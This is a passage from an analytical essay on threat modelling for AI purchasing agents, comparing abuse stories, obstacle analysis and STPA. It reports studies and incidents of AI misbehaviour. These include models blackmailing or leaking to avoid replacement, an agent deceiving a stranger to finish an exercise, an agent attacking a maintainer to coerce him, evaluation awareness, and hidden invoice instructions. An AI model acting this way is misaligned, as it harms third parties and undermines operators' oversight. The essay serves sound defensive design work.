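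Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In separate audits, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test, and that this affected what it did, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the 3.1%.

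None of these figures applies directly to a purchasing assistant. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and UK AISI's researchers limit their claims to security exercises. But the agent had a difficult task, could not use the permitted method, and had access to a forbidden one. A strict deadline and an absent office manager could put a purchasing assistant in the same position.

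### Evidence of agents acting against their operators

Most evidence that agents act against the people they work for comes from invented situations. In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their assigned goal. Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment" and compared the models to insider threats.

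At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. The model whose reasoning it examined misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. That makes it harder to dismiss the results as play-acting, but the scenarios left the models very few other options.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes more realistic tests of whether models working inside an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. Some scenarios threatened the model with replacement, and others varied how much freedom it had. The models could not reliably tell the test runs from real deployment data. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage.

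Anthropic's September assessment also found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it covered. A post on the company's Alignment Science Blog about its research in summer 2026 describes a real case that is closer to retaliation. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The volunteer was not the agent's operator, so the attack was still a harmful way of getting code accepted. Anthropic writes that the agent did it "to coerce him into reversing the decision". An abuse story has to state this kind of purpose, but here the purpose is an interpretation of what the agent did.

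### Putting the agent outside the system

An analyst can fix the template by changing its opening to "As the agent, I want...". An actor has to be outside the system, but the analyst chooses where the system ends, as with the waiter in the restaurant. The small firm could put the language model outside the boundary and leave its tools, its permissions and the program around it inside.

Doing so has a practical advantage. The part that is hard to predict is now the actor, and the remaining system is ordinary software that responds in fixed ways. The team can then ask what the system would let the model do:

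> As the purchasing assistant, I want to have a 900 euro invoice split in two, so that I can pay it without approval.

The program can prevent the harm in this story by adding up each supplier's invoices over a week and requiring approval once the total passes 500 euros. The same rule stops an employee who tries to avoid waiting for approval and a supplier who sends a false invoice for 490 euros every few days.

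Misuse cases can already represent such an actor. Røstad defines an insider as a misuser who also belongs to an authorised group, such as a system's users or a company's employees. In her main example, hospital staff can override the normal limits on reading patient records in an emergency. The override must always be available, so a curious employee can use it too. Røstad draws the insider and the vulnerable function in the same grey because both are weak points that may lead to harm. The purchasing assistant's power to pay small invoices is similar, since the firm cannot remove it without losing most of the assistant's benefit.

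Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related proposal in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This applies even to a model that isn't disloyal, since it could still make a mistake by misreading an email or be compromised by following a fraudster's instructions.

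### Whose motive goes in the story?

The weakness of the repair is the "so that" clause, which states the misuser's goal. In Røstad's method, the team asks what each misuser might want to achieve and uses the answers to find threats. A team can learn what people want by interviewing employees or studying past frauds, but for a model, the team has a record of what the model did and what it wrote while doing it.

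In July 2026, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its tests of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of Claude's statements were more confident than the model's internal state, or inconsistent with it.

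Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often keep such files. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all of the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. If the model were simply bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have favoured stopping.

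This is good evidence of a bias, but it does not identify a motive. The researchers think the model was probably biased towards completing its task, but call this "difficult to analyse". They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its work, whether or not it is sound. Anthropic examined its own training and found no single root cause. It did find biased reasoning in training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on.

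A team writing an abuse user story about the July incident could end it with "so that I complete the exercise" or "because the maintainer is not real", or could leave out the model's aims and blame its training. The record of the run fits all three explanations. Each suggests a different remedy, so a wrong guess could waste a lot of work.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against this kind of guess. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw human traits in behaviour that had simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the scheming research, including studies without proper controls and descriptions that use words for human mental states too freely.

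The replays address part of this criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the amount of evidence in front of the model, repeated the runs and compared several models, which provides much stronger evidence than one alarming transcript. But the criticism still applies to inferring that the model wanted a conclusion because its errors favoured it. An abuse story that begins "I want" attributes a desire to the model, while the replays only support a claim about its behaviour.

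Human insiders are also a poor guide to what a model will do. A company worried about an employee might look for debts, a grievance or an offer from a competitor. It can also rely on most employees' fear of getting caught, whereas Mythos 5 continued after a stranger had publicly exposed its code.

Røstad proposes auditing and awareness training as defences against the curious hospital employee. Auditing should work for an agent too, because the firm can inspect its tool calls. Awareness training teaches users the consequences of misuse, on the assumption that this knowledge will restrain most of them. But several models in the replays carried out the attack even though they could describe the consequences when asked.

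### Leaving the motive blank

The story may not need a motive. OWASP already writes what an attacker "can" do instead of what the attacker wants, and the team can describe the agent in the same way. The motive also told the team when to expect trouble, so something has to replace it. A condition can do that job:

> As the agent, when [condition], I can [action], with the result that [harm].

The three cases from the start of the section all fit:

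> As the agent, when an email announces a future change, I can edit the record at once, with the result that the next payment goes to an account that does not exist.

> As the agent, when an invoice needs approval and nobody is available to give it, I can ask the supplier to split it, so the firm pays 900 euros without approval.

> As the agent, I can delete a rival vendor's offer when it arrives, and as a result the firm never sees a better price.

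Testers can create each of these conditions in an afternoon and count what happens, but they cannot create a motive or check whether they have removed one. The last card applies whether the assistant mistakes the offer for spam or is somehow protecting its own position. In either case, the firm can stop the assistant from deleting email, or keep deleted messages where the office manager can find them.

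The July incident would fit on a similar card: "As the agent, when the permitted methods fail, I can contact people outside the exercise, with the result that I deceive a stranger." UK AISI could have written this without predicting how Mythos 5 would reason. The institute has responded by controlling internet access more tightly and watching tests as they run, which address the action on the card. It also checks that every task has a permitted solution, which addresses the condition that the permitted methods fail. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the summer's incidents at several companies began with different failures but that in all of them the agents "weren't being monitored". A team working from a card about a deceitful agent could easily have been distracted from the lack of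 monitoring.

The firm needs about ten of these cards, fewer than the stories in the grid, because nobody has to write to an input channel for the agent to cause harm. Without the four channels, the grid's 40 open cells reduce to ten pairs of tool and harm. Each card may still have several conditions.

With the motive left blank, the team can't use the attacker's gains, persistence and resources to decide which stories to deal with first, as it did for the others. It can still rank them by the size of the harm and by how often the harm occurs in tests. But the different results for Mythos 5.1 show that a measured rate may depend as much on the test as on the model, so the size of the harm is the safer guide for a small firm.

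The first slot has also become almost useless, since it is filled with "the agent" on every card. The sentence was designed for an attacker and still works, but it now mostly describes a condition that would prevent the firm from getting what it wants, which is close to what requirements engineers call an obstacle.

### When nobody does the checking

Even "as the agent" is too specific when several agents share the work. Suppose the small firm replaces its assistant with two agents, one that orders goods and one that pays for them. The ordering agent leaves the invoices for the paying agent to check, but the paying agent assumes that anything the ordering agent forwards is correct, so the firm pays for paper that never arrived. Neither agent did anything that would look wrong by itself, and no outsider was involved.

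People in a group are less likely to act because each can leave it to the others, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. They traced much of the difference on software and consulting tasks to this effect. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. The finding concerns observable behaviour, so it does not depend on agents feeling less responsible.

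A second agent can make the firm less safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one agent working alone checks 95% of invoices properly and lets 5% through unchecked, while two agents sharing the job each check only 60%. If their omissions are independent, both skip 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the invoices, more than three times as many as the single agent. Each would have to check about 78% for the pair to match the single agent. If both tend to skip the same invoices, such as small ones from familiar suppliers, the unchecked share could rise to as much as 40%.

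The agents do not have to belong to the same team. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. UK AISI reports that agents in later runs found and used these. A card about a single agent in a single run would have missed this, just as it misses instructions that spread from one agent's email to another's.

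Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having them criticise each other. It did help to name one agent as the safety lead, or to have a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. The small firm could do the same with an ordinary user story:

> As the office manager, I want the paying agent to check for proof of delivery before every payment, whatever the ordering agent has told it, so that we pay only for goods we have received.

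## Starting from the harm instead of the attacker

The office manager's story about the paying agent ends with the firm's goal, which is to pay only for goods it has received. An analyst can work backwards from a goal like this by asking what would make it fail, without first imagining an attacker. Requirements engineers call the answers obstacles. Safety engineers have a similar method that starts from the actions a system can take.

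### Obstacles

Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, defines an obstacle to a goal as a condition that may prevent the goal from being achieved. The formal definition has two parts, where G is the goal, O is the obstacle and Dom is a set of facts about the setting:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

Dom ⊭ ¬O

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies" and ¬ means "not". The upper line means that if the obstacle and the facts both hold, the goal must fail. The lower line means that the facts do not rule the obstacle out, so it could happen.

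Suppose a firm's goal is for its purchasing assistant to pay only genuine invoices. The assistant pays any invoice of up to 500 euros that matches an open order. A possible obstacle to the goal is a false invoice for 480 euros that matches an open order, because the assistant would pay it.

The lower line removes worries about things that cannot happen. Somebody might suggest that two orders could share a number, causing the assistant to pay against the wrong one. If the firm's accounting program gives every order a different number, the team can drop this worry until the firm changes the program.

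The word "must" is awkward when the system contains a language model. The assistant may ignore a hidden instruction in an invoice, so the obstacle has to include both the instruction arriving and the assistant obeying it. This leaves open how often the assistant will obey. Van Lamsweerde listed the use of probabilities among his unsolved problems, and *4D-ARE* (2026) objects that goal-based methods assume agents behave consistently, while agents built on language models are probabilistic. The objection is fair as a criticism of the logic, but it matters less for finding obstacles, since at that stage the team only needs to know that the assistant could obey.

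*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies obstacles to another learned system, a pedestrian detector. The goal is for the detector to always notice pedestrians. Obstacles include bad weather and pedestrians who are too small, such as children, and neither requires an attacker. It is useful to separate the two because they have different remedies. More pictures of children in the training data might help with small pedestrians but would do little about fog.

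### Anti-goals and the question of who benefits

Van Lamsweerde considered ordinary obstacle analysis too limited for deliberate attacks, because it records neither what attackers want nor what they can do. He therefore added anti-goals, which are the attacker's own goals, and a procedure for working them out:

1. Negate the system's security goals, such as confidentiality and integrity, for each sensitive item. The results are the initial anti-goals.
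2. For each anti-goal, ask who could benefit from it.
3. Ask why that attacker would want it. The answers are broader anti-goals, which may suggest other attacks.
4. Break each anti-goal into smaller conditions by asking how and why. Stop when each condition is something the attacker can bring about or a weakness in the software.
5. Work out what the attacker can observe and control, and so where the attacker's side ends and the software begins.
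6. Match each thing the attacker must do to an ability, such as eavesdropping or spoofing.

The attacker enters only at step 2, when the analyst already has a list of harms. In an abuse story, the attacker comes first.

Van Lamsweerde's main example is an online bank. The initial anti-goal is that an unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. A thief, a hacker or the bank's own quality assurance team could benefit from this. A thief can obtain the pair in two ways. One is to start with an account number and search for its PIN, which banks usually prevent by allowing only about three attempts. The other is to start with a PIN and search for an account that uses it. If customers' four-digit PINs were evenly spread, a thief who tried one PIN on 10,000 accounts would expect to open about one of them, and no account would register more than one wrong entry.

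The reverse search matches a real attack that other researchers had reported. Van Lamsweerde derived it from the relation between account numbers and PINs, which can be searched in either direction. The derivation used nothing about the thief's character or skills, which is some evidence that a careful look at the harm can do much of what people expect from an attacker persona.

### One goal with and without an attacker

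The same procedure applies to the goal of having the assistant pay only genuine invoices. An invoice is genuine if it comes from the supplier it names, covers goods that the firm ordered and received, and has not already been paid. The goal fails if the assistant pays an invoice that lacks even one of these properties.

An analyst can start by asking only how this could happen. The goods may not have arrived, and the assistant either never looked for a delivery record or relied on one that was wrong. The firm may have paid already, and either the supplier sent the invoice again under a new number or the assistant lost track of its own payment during a long task. Or the firm may never have wanted the goods, and the order list contains an order that nobody approved.

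The analyst can then ask who could benefit, which adds a fraudster who copies the details of a real order, a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice, and someone who keeps sending false invoices until one works. The table lists the conditions at the ends of the branches and who or what could cause each one.

| Condition | Found by asking | Outsider | Staff member | Another agent | Assistant alone |
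|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays without looking for a delivery record | How? | – | – | – | Yes |
| The delivery record is wrong | How? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A paid invoice comes back under a new number | How? | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| The assistant loses track of a payment it has made | How? | – | – | – | Yes |
| The order list contains an order nobody approved | How? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
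| A false invoice copies the details of a real order | Who benefits? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the assistant to skip a check | Who benefits? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| False invoices keep arriving, each worded differently, until one works | Who benefits? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Some of these conditions cause harm only in combination. A wrong delivery record costs the firm money only if an invoice arrives for the missing goods, and hidden text has no effect unless the assistant follows it.

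Five of the eight conditions came up before anyone mentioned an attacker. Two of them involve only the assistant, so a team that began with "As an attacker" would probably have missed both. The other three can arise with or without an attacker. For example, a delivery record can be wrong because a supplier forged the delivery note or because an employee ticked the wrong box.

The attacker question was still useful because it led to conditions that honest mistakes would not produce. An honest supplier might send one confusing invoice but would not send fifty variations of it, and nobody accidentally hides an instruction to skip a check. A different analyst might have thought of these conditions earlier or put them on different branches, so the split between five and three is only an illustration.

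### Several aircraft at once

Van Lamsweerde's best argument for keeping the attacker is that considering one can change how likely a team thinks an obstacle is. His example is an air traffic control component that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. An ordinary obstacle analysis might miss the possibility that several planes crash into neighbouring buildings at almost the same time, or dismiss it as extremely unlikely. An analyst who considers terrorists and their aim of damaging symbols of economic power could reach a totally different conclusion.

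An attacker can combine failures that have separate causes and would rarely coincide by accident. Suppose that, by accident, one delivery record in 200 is wrong and a supplier bills for missing goods once in 200 orders. If the two mistakes are independent, they affect the same order once in 200 × 200 = 40,000 orders, and a small firm could reasonably ignore the combination. But a dishonest supplier can cause both at once, as often as he likes, by forging a delivery note and sending the bill.

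The argument shows that a team needs to consider attackers when it estimates probabilities, but not that it should begin with them. The firm could identify the incorrect delivery record as a problem by asking how its goal might fail, and consider forgery only when deciding how seriously to take it. The danger is that a team will discard "unlikely" conditions before asking who could benefit from them.

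### Asking about each action

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, an analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and considers every control action, such as a command to apply an aircraft's brakes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For example, it is unsafe to brake during a normal take-off or to fail to brake on landing.

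A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the purchasing assistant's "pay invoice", they could look like this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not pay a genuine invoice when it is due | The supplier stops delivering |
| Given | The assistant pays when the goods have not arrived | The firm pays for nothing |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant pays before anyone has inspected the goods | The firm cannot withhold money for damaged ones |
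| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single payment | – |

Duration matters only for continuous actions, and a payment happens all at once. If the firm later lets the assistant set up standing orders, the last row will apply, because the assistant might leave one running after a contract ends.

Abuse stories easily miss the kind of harm in the top row, where the assistant does nothing, because their writers imagine someone who wants it to do something. The firm's own defences can cause this harm. In a busy week, the weekly cap of 1,500 euros could leave a genuine invoice unpaid while the office manager is on holiday.

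Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to consider whether an action's parameters could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For a payment, the amount can be wrong, and the account number roughly corresponds to the direction. A team that asks when a payment could go to the wrong account would find the supplier fraud, the misread email and the account that does not open until March.

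The handbook requires the context to describe actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "The assistant pays when the goods have not arrived" is correct, while "the assistant pays when it wrongly believes the goods have arrived" mixes an unsafe action with one of its causes. This rule suits language models because a team can finish the list of unsafe actions without deciding what the model believed or wanted.

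The last step is to look for causes. The assistant might have received a false delivery record, misread a correct one, or not received one in time. Leveson and Thomas add security at this step as "one additional possibility", by asking how an adversary could have forged, changed or blocked the information. The attacker therefore enters even later than in van Lamsweerde's procedure.

They call the four categories "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe control action fits into one of them. A team can still miss contexts in which an action is unsafe. The firm, for example, could fill in all four rows and overlook the forged delivery note.

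### STPA applied to AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason. Nobody attacked the agent, and it completed its task.

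The researchers first list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy, and colleagues who value prompt notice could miss a change. Two rules follow: an email must not reveal the user's private information to its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change. A team thinking only about leaks could satisfy the first rule by stopping the agent from sending email, but that would break the second.

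Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent, but found no violation when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result applies to a model of the agent, not a working agent, and it depends on correct labels for which data is private.

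*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. In one unsafe control action, the company's safety staff give the command to stop the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen without any component failing, because the staff notice the problem but have to follow a slow procedure, or because the warning reaches them late. At the small firm, stopping the assistant was the office manager's job, and nobody else could do it while she was away.

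Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of their scenarios occur in practice. They expect that other analysts using the same documents would identify different hazards, so STPA probably does not solve disagreement between teams. They did not rank the hazards, because they lacked data on how often each one happens.

They paired STPA with another safety method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to see how ordinary variations in people's work could add up to harm. One result was that a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and so tends to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently. The office manager could make the same mistake with the assistant's reports. But FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it could miss an agent that deliberately evades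 its controls, and other methods that start without an attacker may have the same gap.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts prompts for finding what could cause a loss of control in each part of a system that contains AI, and demonstrates them on agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency. The prompts cover a simple arrangement and do not yet fully address several agents working together. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. The analysis led to 21 principles for what the tool writes and eight for the software around it, each tied to a point in the code that enforces it. A firm that uses a language model in its own hazard analysis would have a similar reason to examine the model's part in that analysis.

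The Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026) presents the security version of STPA as "thinking like the defender". Its slides cite the institute's research on generative AI red teaming, which found that testers concentrate on the model instead of the whole system and do not connect their attacks to real-world harm. STPA makes that connection because each unsafe action must lead to a listed hazard.

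These applications show that analysts can use STPA to describe plausible failures of AI agents, including failures without an attacker. None of them tested whether a team finds more known threats with STPA than with abuse stories or a checklist.

### Goals nobody wrote down

An analyst who negates goals can find only violations of listed goals. In the supplier fraud, the assistant pays a genuine invoice, so it meets the goal of paying only genuine invoices, but the money goes to a thief. None of the eight conditions in the table covers this, because the firm never listed getting the money to the supplier as a goal.

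Van Lamsweerde reduces the problem by starting with general patterns for properties such as confidentiality and integrity, which an analyst applies to each sensitive item. For the supplier records, the integrity pattern gives the goal that only authorised people change an account number. But security goals are not always enough. In one of van Lamsweerde's case studies, on an online shop with a separate payment service, the useful starting point was the failure of an ordinary business goal, "the item is sent but not paid".

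In STPA, if an analyst finds a worrying action that leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas suggest that a hazard may be missing. The firm could notice the wrong account number when it considers the direction of a payment, and then add the missing goal. Doshi and colleagues' list of affected people would also help, since the supplier values getting paid.

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, have designers ask how a system could succeed at its function but fail ethically or safely. In their example, a medical agent mistakes a harmless irregular heartbeat for cardiac arrest and performs its function by giving the patient an electric shock. For each such case, the designers record the action, its outcome, and an alternative that would have turned out better, such as calling a nurse.

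Almohammadi and colleagues then set a threshold at which the agent has to slow down or hand over to a person. In a simulation, this reduced silent failures to almost zero, compared with 96% for a system that relied on sensors alone. They also applied the threshold to recorded runs of seven language models in 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. It raised the refusal rate for only two models, both of which already refused more than 80% of the tasks. One went from 84.1% to 90.9%.

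The threshold depends partly on how slowly users respond to the agent's prompts and how often they refuse or abandon them. An assistant that quietly pays the wrong account doesn't prompt anyone, so this signal would probably not help the small firm, though the designers' question is still useful without it.

No question guarantees a complete list of goals, and no list of attackers is complete either. But people at the firm know what they want from the assistant much better than they know who might attack it, and they would often recognise a missing goal at once if somebody mentioned it.

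### A story with several possible sources

Alexander, in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, invents an attacker when the harm has none. Besides his malicious weather, he suggests Simple Simon, who presses the wrong button, and Jack Frost, who damages delicate components. These characters are memorable, and Sindre and Opdahl's definition also allows inadvertent misuse. But each character draws attention to a single cause. If the firm writes a card about Simple Simon ticking the wrong delivery, it may fix the tick box and overlook the forged note.

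The cards about the agent already state a condition, an action and a harm. STPA suggests including what the agent fails to do, and the table of invoice conditions suggests adding a list of possible sources, in which an attacker is one entry:

> When [condition], the agent [does or fails to do something], causing [harm]. The source could be an attacker, a staff member, another agent, the agent alone, or something else.

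For the wrong delivery record, the firm could write:

> If the delivery record is wrong, the assistant pays for goods that never arrived, and the firm loses up to 500 euros. The error could come from a supplier who forges a delivery note, an employee who ticks the wrong order, a courier's agent that reports the wrong parcel, or the assistant itself, if it files a note under the wrong order.

The form also works for harm by omission:

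> When payments have used up the weekly cap, the assistant does not pay a genuine invoice, so the supplier stops delivering. The cause could be a busy week, an employee ordering too much, the assistant ordering the same goods twice, or a fraudster sending false invoices.

The firm can use the list of sources to judge a defence. Suppose an employee has to scan a barcode on each parcel, and only the scan can create a delivery record. This stops the forged note, the courier's agent and the assistant's filing mistake, but not an employee who scans the wrong parcel. Checking the sender of each delivery note would stop only some forgeries. Having the office manager inspect every delivery would cover all four, but may take more of her time than the firm will accept.

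Van Lamsweerde's countermeasures differ in the same way. One is to give a task to a less vulnerable agent, for example by having an ordinary program, instead of the assistant, check the delivery record. This helps whether the assistant is deceived or careless. Another is to prevent the attacker from controlling a condition, which does nothing about accidents.

The firm also needs different evidence for each source. It can count employees' past errors and run tests to find the assistant's. For an attacker, it still has to consider gains, persistence and resources, and the full abuse story remains the best way to do that. The firm can rank the card by whichever source makes the harm most likely, so that a harm that rarely happens by accident still ranks high if an attacker could easily cause it through fraud.

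A tired team could copy the same list of sources onto every card without thinking about them. Alexander anticipated a similar complaint, that misuse cases might be little more than headings in a template. He replied that a heading is worthwhile if it reminds people to ask a question and they find even one requirement. The same defence is reasonable for the list if the team names a specific way each source could cause the condition.

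The combined form is a synthesis that none of these papers proposes. Apparently no one has studied its coverage, or whether teams using it agree with each other more than teams writing abuse stories do. The evidence for using its parts in security is also thin. By 2004, van Lamsweerde's original goal method had been used in more than 25 industrial projects, but he had tried the version with anti-goals in only four case studies. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (October 2026) reported finding no earlier empirical study of how teams work out requirements, by any method, for systems built on generative AI agents.
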